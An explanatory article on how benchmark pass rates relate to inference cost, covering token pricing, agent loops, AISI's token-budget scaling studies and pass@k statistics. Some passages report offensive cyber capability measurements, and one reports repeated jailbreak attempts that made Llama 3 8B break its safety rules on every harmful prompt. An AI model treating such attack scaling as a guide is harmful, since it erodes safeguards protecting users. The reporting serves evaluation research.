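# Pass rate and inference cost in language model benchmarks

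## What pass rate and cost per sample measure

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text one small piece at a time. Developers and buyers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real bugs from open-source software projects, and an attempt succeeds if the project's tests pass after the model's repair. The AIME, an American school mathematics contest, is also used as a benchmark. Its answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can check them. The pass rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a system solves.

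The cost per sample is what one attempt at one task costs. Each attempt uses chips in a data centre, and most testers pay a provider to use them. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared systems that write code and found that some with about the same accuracy differed in cost by almost a factor of a hundred. A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without the cost per sample.

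Pass rate can also mean the probability that a system solves a given task in one attempt. Models choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 five times on each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME. It answered correctly in 137 of the 150 attempts, or 91.3%. Five tries at one problem give little information about other problems, so Moon treated only the 30 problems as independent, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 81.3% to 98.7%. On a benchmark that small, a gap of a few percentage points between two models may be due to chance.

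### Tokens and their prices

Models handle text as tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of three-quarters of an English word per token. Providers charge by the token because the computation a request needs grows in proportion to its tokens, as *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) explains.

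Providers quote prices per million tokens, with different rates for different types of token. Input tokens are everything the buyer sends, such as instructions, documents and the earlier part of a conversation. Output tokens are what the model generates, and they usually cost several times as much. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, in which they work through the problem before giving the visible answer. The buyer does not see these but pays for them at the output rate. Cached tokens are input that the provider processed and stored during an earlier call. Reusing them typically costs a tenth of the input rate, and less on some models.

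The cost of an attempt is the count of each type of token times its price, summed over the types:

cost per sample = (uncached input tokens × input rate) + (cached tokens × cached rate) + (output tokens, including reasoning × output rate)

OpenAI's rate card gives the same formula. Two of the three counts depend heavily on how the model behaves, so the rates alone do not determine which model is cheaper. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave one AIME problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at $14 per million output tokens, and to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, at $3. Both got it right. GPT-5.2 used 1,023 output tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 12,335, nearly all of them for reasoning, so the answer cost about 1.4 cents from GPT-5.2 and 3.7 cents from Gemini 3 Flash. In 21.8% of 252 comparisons between pairs of models, the model with the lower list price cost more to run.

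Users can change how many tokens a model uses by setting its reasoning effort, which controls how long it thinks before it answers. The levels for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The price per token is the same at every level, so the cost of a run changes with the number of tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which a typical run cost $0.117 at low effort and $0.561 at max.

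A token budget, by contrast, is the maximum number of tokens a system may use on one attempt. A low budget can waste money. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns developers that a model may reach the limit while it is still reasoning, so the buyer pays for the input and the reasoning but receives no visible answer. A benchmark counts that attempt as a failure.

### An attempt that takes forty turns

Many benchmarks now test agents. The model reads the task, then repeatedly issues a command and reads the result until it finishes or runs out of budget. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that carries out its commands, manages its memory and decides when to stop. Anthropic describes it as the system that lets a model act as an agent.

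The loop has a large effect on cost because the model retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the whole history on every turn. The example here uses illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens, the standard rates in autumn 2026 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (the latter listed in Anthropic's *Pricing*). An agent takes 40 turns and writes 1,000 tokens on each. Its context, the text it has to read, starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a turn, so it reads 83,000 tokens on the last turn and 1.76 million over the whole attempt.

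| Type of token | Count | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, appearing for the first time | 83,000 | $0.166 | $0.166 |
| Input, repeated from earlier turns | 1,677,000 | $3.354 | $0.335 |
| Output | 40,000 | $0.400 | $0.400 |
| Total | 1,800,000 | $3.92 | $0.90 |

Caching cuts the bill by more than three-quarters without changing the pass rate, because the model receives the same text and the provider only avoids repeating work. In practice the saving is slightly smaller, since both OpenAI and Anthropic now charge 1.25 times the input rate to store text in the cache, which brings the total to about $0.94.

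The length of an attempt has a large effect on its cost. If the same agent took 80 turns, it would read 6.7 million tokens, almost four times as many, and the attempt would cost $14.24 without caching and $2.44 with it.

Smékal measured similar proportions in real runs. In that experiment, 96.3% of input came from the cache (95% in the example), and output made up 2.7% of the tokens (2% in the example) but 51.1% of the dollars (44% in the example). Shortening the prompt therefore saved little. Cost depended mainly on the number of turns, and the two correlated almost perfectly among the successful runs. Smékal points out that different prices or less effective caching would change these proportions.

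The cost of a sample can also vary widely. Moon's 30 calls to Claude Fable 5, a larger Anthropic model, had a median cost of 10 cents but an average of 22 cents, because a few problems led to very long reasoning; one call cost $1.99. The average is the right number for a budget, and it has to include failed attempts, since the buyer pays for those too. Dividing the cost of one attempt by its probability of success gives the cost per correct answer.

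### Four things called cost

When people write that one system costs less than another, they may mean that it uses fewer tokens, costs fewer dollars at list price, requires less computation, or costs less when all expenses are included. Which system costs less can depend on the measure.

Token counts are the most durable record because prices change from month to month. Anyone who has the counts for each type of token can recalculate the cost at current prices, which is why Kapoor and colleagues ask testers to publish them beside the dollar figures. A total alone is much less useful because token types have different prices. In the forty-turn example, 93% of the tokens are cached input, the cheapest type. The amount of text in a token also varies between models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compares ten tokenizers on the same texts and finds that the number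 of characters per token differs by roughly 20–50% between the extremes for most kinds of text, and by 100% for numbers and emojis. Token counts are therefore safest for comparing runs of the same model.

Most cost charts use list prices in dollars, which buyers need when choosing between models. These prices depend on the seller as well as the model. A list price may include a profit or be set at a loss, and outsiders seldom know which. A large company may also charge less simply because of its size. Several companies may sell the same open-weight model at different prices on the same day, because its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) are public and anyone can run it. A closed model is available only through its developer or licensed partners, so buyers have little chance to shop around.

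Cost per sample also depends on the rate the buyer pays. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Sol at half, standard and double rates, depending on the service the buyer picks, so the forty-turn attempt could cost $0.45, $0.90 or $1.80 for the same tokens. Large customers negotiate their own terms. Some advertised prices are temporary promotions, which Anthropic's rate card says are not list prices. Two charts of the same model may therefore show different costs and both be correct.

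A new tokenizer can raise costs even if the price per token stays the same. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it kept the previous version's rates, but the new tokenizer turned the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, found that costs rose by 12–27% for customers of the reseller OpenRouter who had switched, except on short prompts.

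Computation, the work the chips do, is a better measure than price for comparing how efficiently two designs use hardware, because it doesn't change when a company cuts its prices. But developers of closed models rarely disclose it, and substitutes for it can mislead. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of the developer Mistral, which promoted a model with a chart that plotted its own and rival models against active parameters, the parameters a model uses for each token. On that chart, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and Meta's Llama 2 13B had about the same number of active parameters, but in June 2024 the provider Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral.

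Total cost includes expenses other than tokens. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and, for agents it hosts, $0.08 per hour of running time; in its example of a one-hour coding session, running time is 8 cents of a 70-cent bill. The larger expenses usually don't appear on the provider's invoice. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, argues that spending should ideally include everything, such as the cost of an experiment that the agent runs. Someone may also have to check and repair the answer, and ten minutes of a programmer's time costs more than the forty-turn attempt at any of the prices above. Benchmarks nearly always leave out the cost of checking because their tasks come with automatic graders. Total cost determines whether a system is worth using, but it is the hardest cost to compare because it depends as much on the workplace as on the model.

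Unless the text specifies otherwise, cost per sample means tokens or dollars at list price, the two that testers publish.

### Moving along a curve and shifting to another

A tester can raise the spending per task for one model in one harness, by increasing the reasoning effort or the token budget, and record the pass rate each time. Plotting pass rate against spending gives the inference scaling curve. METR writes this curve as a function s(x), where s is the score an agent reaches with an expenditure of x. Spending more on the same system moves to a larger x on the same curve.

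Changing the model or the harness replaces the curve of pass rate against cost with a new one. A harness that gives the model shorter command results, for example, may need fewer tokens for the same repair. The new curve may be higher, with a better pass rate for the same money, or further to the left, with the same pass rate for less money. It may also cross the old curve, in which case the better choice depends on the budget. Turning on caching in the forty-turn example moves the agent's curve to the left if the horizontal axis is in dollars, but doesn't move it if the axis is in tokens.

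Most published charts show neither of these movements on its own. They are scatter plots with one dot per model, and each dot is a point from a different curve. In Moon's AIME results, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of 30 problems at 2.3 cents a call, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. These results don't show what Terra would have solved at nine times the cost, because nobody spent that much on it. The two models come from different companies and have different rates. They also ran at different efforts, because Moon left the setting unspecified for both, and the default is medium for Terra and high for Fable 5.

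Moon's data contain one small comparison in which the model, prices and problems stayed fixed while reasoning effort changed. GPT-5.4-mini solved four of five problems at both low and high effort, and a call cost 1.0 cent at low effort and 4.1 cents at high effort. Five problems are far too few to show that the extra reasoning was useless, but any difference in pass rate would have been a return on the extra spending.

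A scatter plot can slope upwards even if every model in it has a flat curve, because companies charge more for their more capable models. It can also look flat while the individual curves rise steeply, if the cheaper models are run at high effort. The cost-performance frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on pass rate without costing more, has the same ambiguity. Its points usually come from several curves, so a step up from one point to the next may reflect a larger budget for the same model or a switch to a different model.

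## What one model gains from a larger budget

To separate the effect of a larger budget from that of a different model, testers need to run one model on the same tasks over a wide range of budgets, which most don't do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published such an experiment in June 2026 in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) kept the harness and prompts fixed, raised the token budget far above the usual level, and tracked how many tasks each model had solved as it used more tokens.

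### How the institute drew its curves

The main experiment ran six models on each of five benchmarks. Three of the models came from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The experiment varied the budget but kept every model at high reasoning effort, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call.

On three of the benchmarks, the model could run commands and code. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work on a computer's command line (86 tasks), SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real software (100 tasks), and FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify (12 tasks). The model had no tools on the other two. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields (100 tasks). HealthBench Hard contains medical conversations, which another language model grades against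 checklists that doctors wrote (100 tasks).

They also reused AISI's earlier data from two cybersecurity tests, which covered a partly different group of models. One has 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

The limit for one attempt was 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million on the other three main benchmarks. In the cyber tests it was 50 million, or 100 million for The Last Ones. These totals include the history that is sent again each turn, so the agent writes far fewer tokens than the limits suggest. In the forty-turn example above, it wrote only 40,000 of the 1.8 million tokens.

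Two changes to the harness made it possible to use such budgets. First, the harness used context compaction, replacing earlier turns with a summary written by the model once the running text passed 130,000 tokens. Second, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, whereas most evaluations stop at the first. To prevent endless loops, another language model ended the attempt when it judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent.

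Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In the first, the harness reported only that the answer had been saved, so the model had to decide whether to continue. In the second, which the researchers call oracle feedback, the harness reported whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. A correct answer then ended the attempt. The cyber data cover only the oracle feedback condition.

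To compute a curve, the researchers noted the token count at which each attempt first reached its best score. Up to that point the attempt contributes zero, and from then on it contributes that score:

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

An inference scaling curve shows a model's average score across all attempts at each token budget. Each attempt counts as zero until the budget reaches the number of tokens it had used when it first achieved its best score, and counts as that score from then on. Suppose that three of five attempts at a task succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 8 million tokens. The curve rises to 20% at 0.4 million tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 8 million. One set of long runs therefore gives the pass rate at every smaller budget, provided that the model would have worked in the same way under a tighter limit.

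A curve computed this way can never fall, because an attempt keeps its credit even if the model finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last answer in the runs without feedback, the solve rate dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. It did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct repair kept it. Elsewhere, the curves somewhat overstate how often a user who takes the final answer would get a correct one.

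### Gains beyond the usual budget

The researchers compared their limits with the budgets that published evaluations typically allow, but 42 of the 61 sources they checked gave no token budget. Terminal-Bench limits time and SWE-Bench Pro limits turns, so for these two the researchers counted the tokens their own runs had used when those limits would have applied.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase in tokens |
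|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gains are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget. Terminal-Bench gained only 1.3 points, but its budget grew by a factor of only 1.4, so its gain per tenfold increase was almost as large as FrontierMath's. HealthBench gained almost nothing although its budget grew 625-fold.

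The spreads on the two largest gains are nearly as big as the gains. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving, so the average describes neither group well. With only 12 problems, each problem also changes the pass rate by more than eight points.

Most of the gain on the software benchmarks comes within the budgets testers already allow, which run to many millions of tokens. AISI's general-audience summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%.

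To decide whether a curve had reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget:

gain per tenfold increase = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Dividing a model's gain over the last doubling of its budget by log₁₀ 2, about 0.30, gives the gain per tenfold increase. A curve counted as flat if the result was below one point. This test is strict, because a gain of about 0.3 points over the last doubling fails it. On SWE-Bench Pro, where each model made 500 attempts in each condition, two successes during the last doubling were enough to keep its curve from counting as flat. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts, one was enough.

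All six models were still improving at the cap on Terminal-Bench, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving. The oldest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low level, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. Its average gain was almost exactly at the one-point threshold, so small differences decided whether a model counted as still improving. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

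A curve can also go flat because the model stopped using tokens. Without feedback, every HealthBench attempt ended because the model kept repeating its answer, as did 98% of attempts on Humanity's Last Exam and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro. Terminal-Bench was the only benchmark where a large share of attempts, 34%, ran out of tokens. Once an attempt has ended, its score on the curve stays the same up to the cap. The flat HealthBench curve is weak evidence about what 10 million tokens of medical reasoning could achieve, since hardly any attempt used that many. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that HealthBench may depend mainly on what a model already knows, but also that their harness or the automatic grader may be at fault.

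### Why it matters whether an agent can check its work

Extra tokens improve an answer only if the agent can use them productively, usually by finding out that its current answer is wrong. An agent repairing software can run the program, read the error message and try something else, so even a failed attempt gives it new information. When a model answers a factual question without tools, a second attempt draws on the same information as the first, so the model has little basis for choosing between the two answers. AISI reports the strongest gains in code, cybersecurity and mathematics, where such checks are easy.

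Comparing the two feedback conditions tests this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, where a model cannot check its own answers, submitting further answers raised the solve rate by 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it did not. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, where the agent can run code, feedback made no statistically significant difference to how many tasks the models eventually solved. With feedback, though, models on Terminal-Bench got 90% of the gain from resubmission within five answers, compared with 14 without it, presumably because they could change course sooner.

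On SWE-Bench Pro, the agent can also run code, but feedback still raised the gain from 12.7 to 16.0 points, probably because the agent's own checks miss some of the faults that the benchmark's tests detect. On HealthBench, the model had no tools, but feedback made no significant difference. The harness reported only a total score, so the model could not tell which checklist items it had missed.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

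A tester with 10 million tokens can use them on a single attempt or on ten attempts of 1 million each. AISI calls the first serial spending and the second parallel spending. A long attempt gives the agent room to explore and correct mistakes. Several short attempts give it fresh starts, which help if it tends to get stuck early on a bad idea.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at the same total budget. They used pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts solves it, with k equal to 1 or 10.

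| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten short attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

The first two columns of results are averages at each benchmark's cap. At budgets below the one in the last column, splitting the tokens between several attempts lowers the pass rate, because no single attempt gets far enough. A repair to a large program may take more than a million tokens before there is anything to test, while an exam question needs only a few thousand. Splitting therefore starts to help at a smaller budget on the two benchmarks without tools than on the other three.

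Splitting the budget into several attempts helped newer models less on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. Newer models seem to make better use of a long run, so starting over helps them less.

The comparison gives both arrangements the same budget, but they don't necessarily spend the same amount. On the benchmarks without tools, most long attempts ended early when the model began repeating itself, whereas each of the ten separate attempts had its own budget. Part of the advantage of ten attempts may therefore come from spending more.

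The other weakness is the grader on HealthBench. The researchers regraded a sample of answers with two stronger models and found that the original grader's errors were large, with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, but were about as often too high as too low. They concluded that such errors could not explain the gain. These errors do cancel out in an average, but not when only one of ten answers needs a good grade, because each answer is another chance for the grader to give too high a grade. Some of the 28-point gain on HealthBench therefore probably comes from grading errors. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is much more reliable, since the grader there accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

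### What newer models gain from the same budget

McFadyen and colleagues also compared a newer model's curve with an older one's and separated the difference into changes in reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them. Better reach and reliability raise the curve, and better efficiency moves it to the left.

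The researchers fitted a regression for each benchmark to estimate how these quantities changed with model release date, for tasks of average difficulty. The table shows the estimated difference between the oldest and newest models, which were released ten months apart for the main benchmarks and a year apart for the capture-the-flag tasks.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
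|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | no clear change |
| Capture the flag | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress comes mainly from reach and reliability. That is true in general, but a 75% cut in output tokens is a large saving for anyone paying for capture-the-flag runs. The FrontierMath figures call for the most caution because they rest on 12 published problems, which the newer models may have seen in training.

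Efficiency is also hard to compare fairly because newer models solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. AISI therefore repeated the analysis using only the tasks that every model could solve. The saving on capture-the-flag tasks fell to about 60%, while the savings on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro grew slightly. AISI also reports that, despite the average savings, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

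The size of the budget therefore affects how much progress a test detects. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, newer models had higher pass rates than older ones, and their pass rates rose faster with budget, so the gap widened as the budget grew. A tester who stops every model at a small budget sees a smaller gap than a larger budget would show.

### Caps that cut off the longest tasks

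When an attempt fails because it hit its token budget, the tester learns only that the model needed more tokens than it got. Statisticians call such data censored. Budget censoring can distort comparisons because it affects long tasks most.

AISI compared the number of tokens an agent needs for a task with the time a skilled person would take. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, it used the successful run with the fewest tokens by any model. The token count rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times the tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. This implies a steeper rise than the fitted exponent, so it can only be a rough guide.

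Suppose an agent uses 1 million tokens on a one-hour task. With a budget of 2.5 million, it would run out on any task longer than 2.5 hours if token use grows in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1.0), or 3.7 hours if the exponent is 0.7, however capable the agent is. A real example is The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

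Successes late in a run are also common enough to affect the overall pass rate. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Older models gained less from the larger budgets. AISI and Irregular write that until around November 2025, many models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes.

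Budget censoring matters most for the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. It also estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 under the same cap.

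AISI later estimated that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the 80% horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. For models of the past year, the fitted trend is about 60% steeper at the higher cap, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it extends the fitted curve past the tasks AISI had tested. In May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more.

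AISI kept its token cap low because without it the newest models solved so many tasks that nobody could calculate a horizon, and because a constant cap keeps results comparable from year to year. AISI acknowledged that the cap understates what the models can do. With the cap at 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt.

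Mythos Preview, however, solved all six tasks on every attempt under the cap. The strongest model could therefore complete tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens, far fewer than the rule of thumb suggests. AISI expects that the number of tokens a task needs may fall as models improve, and these results indicate that it already has for some tasks. How much a cap understates a model's ability depends on the model's efficiency as well as the length of the tasks.

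Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar effect. It timed ten security professionals and measured horizons at a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a horizon of about three hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex with a budget of 2 million tokens. According to a summary of the research, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, rerunning the model's failed tasks with 10 million tokens raised the figure from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Part of that rise would have happened without a larger budget, because the model got a second try at the tasks it had failed and kept credit for those it had passed.

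### Whether a score should be a curve

If a model's score is still rising when a test stops, the published score depends on the tester's budget as well as on the model. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference, Noam Brown argues that single numbers hide trends in both capability and safety. He proposes that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute. He also wants developers' safety frameworks to account for what a model can do when someone spends heavily on running it.

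Joel Becker, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, reaches a similar view from METR's experience with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research tasks. He and his colleagues expected the models of the time to stop improving after a few independent attempts, but as they collected more data, the scores never quite leveled off. Becker notes that a single attempt usually does level off over time, but an agent on RE-Bench can see its own score, so a harness can run many attempts and keep the best one.

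Becker proposes that an AI should get "adequate" labour, meaning enough tokens for its performance to plateau or, for people who care about cost, as much money as a human would cost for the same job. Many benchmarks give agents less than this. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, an agent spends at most a few dollars on a task that would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars. On PaperBench, which asks for the replication of research papers, humans scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long.

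A larger budget is not always enough, as another of Becker's examples shows. On PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours to improve a small language model, but some agents stop after two to four. Raising the limit would not change these short runs. A harness could make the agents continue, but the extra hours might not help. Longer runs tend to score higher, but this may be because runs that are going well last longer.

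The main objection to large budgets is cost. If each doubling adds the same number of points, each further point costs more. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens then adds as many points as going from 1 to 2 million, but costs 25 times as much. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. At the average cost, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would come to about $3,550 per model, which a government institute can afford more easily than a university group. Becker accepts that benchmark authors have good reason to economise.

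*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of the research-replication benchmark CORE-Bench, says that brute-force spending is useful for finding the upper bound of a model's ability, but that most practitioners care just as much about what the answer costs. Someone assessing whether a model could help a well-funded attacker needs results at large budgets, while a company that wants bugs fixed needs to know the budget at which each fix is cheapest. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per correct answer at each budget. On hard cyber tasks, it first fell as the budget grew, because a tiny budget produces almost no successes. It then rose because the extra tokens went mostly to attempts that had already gone wrong. Even a buyer who wants a single number needs results at a range of budgets to find the lowest cost.

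On some benchmarks, plotting scores against budget adds little. HealthBench scores barely moved between 16,000 and 10 million tokens, so one score at the usual budget fairly summarizes how models perform in that harness. AISI and Irregular note that METR's results for some software tasks also show less gain at high budgets than their own cyber results do. Nobody can yet predict which tasks will behave like HealthBench and which like RE-Bench, and Becker writes that METR does not know where the limits of token scaling lie. AISI is trying to forecast high-budget scores from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks on each benchmark.

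The remaining objection is that correctness feedback overstates the models' gains. Such feedback is realistic in programming, where there are often tests to run, and in security tasks, where a stolen flag either works or doesn't. But a person who asks a model a hard question in history or chemistry usually has no answer key. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points from budget beyond the usual amount with this feedback and 8.3 without it, and the smaller figure still includes correct answers that the model later abandoned. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, because a model told "incorrect" after each answer could work through the options.

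## Retrying and the cost of a correct answer

Someone who can tell whether an answer is correct can try again after a failure. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

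A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of solving it within five attempts and an 89% chance within ten. Each retry cuts the chance of failure by a fifth, so it shrinks exponentially.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repetition helps in practice. They had small open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, make up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real software bugs, they stopped at 250 attempts to save money. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

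That is a large gain, but far smaller than the formula seems to predict. If every bug had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 25 attempts would have solved almost 99% of them. Brown and colleagues found that for most models and tasks the logarithm of pass@k followed a power law in k, a much slower improvement than an exponential one.

### Why a whole benchmark improves more slowly

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. They plotted Brown and colleagues' data separately for each of 128 mathematics problems. On every problem the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. Only the average over all the problems followed a power law.

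Because tasks differ in difficulty, early attempts solve the easy ones and leave mostly tasks the model has little chance of solving. The average failure rate after many attempts therefore depends almost entirely on how many tasks have a success probability close to zero.

A Beta distribution makes this precise. It is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The smaller a is, the more tasks the model almost never solves. To get the average failure rate after k attempts, multiply the density by (1 − p)^k and integrate over all values of p. The extra factor merges with (1 − p)^(b−1), so the result is the same integral with b + k in place of b:

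average failure rate = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b) ≈ constant × k^(−a) for large k

Here B(a, b) is the number that makes the density integrate to 1. The table shows three imaginary benchmarks on which a model solves half the tasks at the first attempt.

| Success probabilities of the tasks | Pass rate, 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
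| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 (a = 1, b = 1) | 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| Mostly near 0 or 1 (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 50% | 82.4% | 94.4% |

With a = 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts, and with a = 0.25 it takes sixteen times as many. Two models with the same single-attempt score can therefore gain very different amounts from retries.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law doesn't require a Beta distribution. Under mild conditions, a benchmark shows a power law exactly when the density of success probabilities behaves like one near zero. They also found a case without a power law in other researchers' repeated attempts to make several models break their safety rules. Llama 3 8B broke them on every harmful prompt within the number of tries allowed. With no nearly impossible prompts to slow the decline, the attacks' average failure rate fell faster than any power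 law.

The result also lets a tester forecast pass@k for a large k from far fewer attempts per task, by fitting a distribution to the success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that this takes 100 to 10,000 times less computation than fitting a line to the observed pass@k curve, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) develops the idea further. These forecasts are uncertain for tasks the model never solved in the sample, which may be very hard or impossible for it. The Pythia models, an older open-weight family, solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts per problem.

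### What retrying assumes

The formula for pass@k assumes independent attempts, and evidence from one model suggests that fresh attempts with the same prompt are close to independent. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed logs in which a small Llama model tried each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. The model's success rate on a given problem varied between sessions little more than chance would produce. But attempts are independent only if you know how hard the task is. Otherwise, a failure is evidence that the task is hard, which is why the benchmark average improves slowly with more attempts. Attempts also stop being independent if the model can see its earlier answers.

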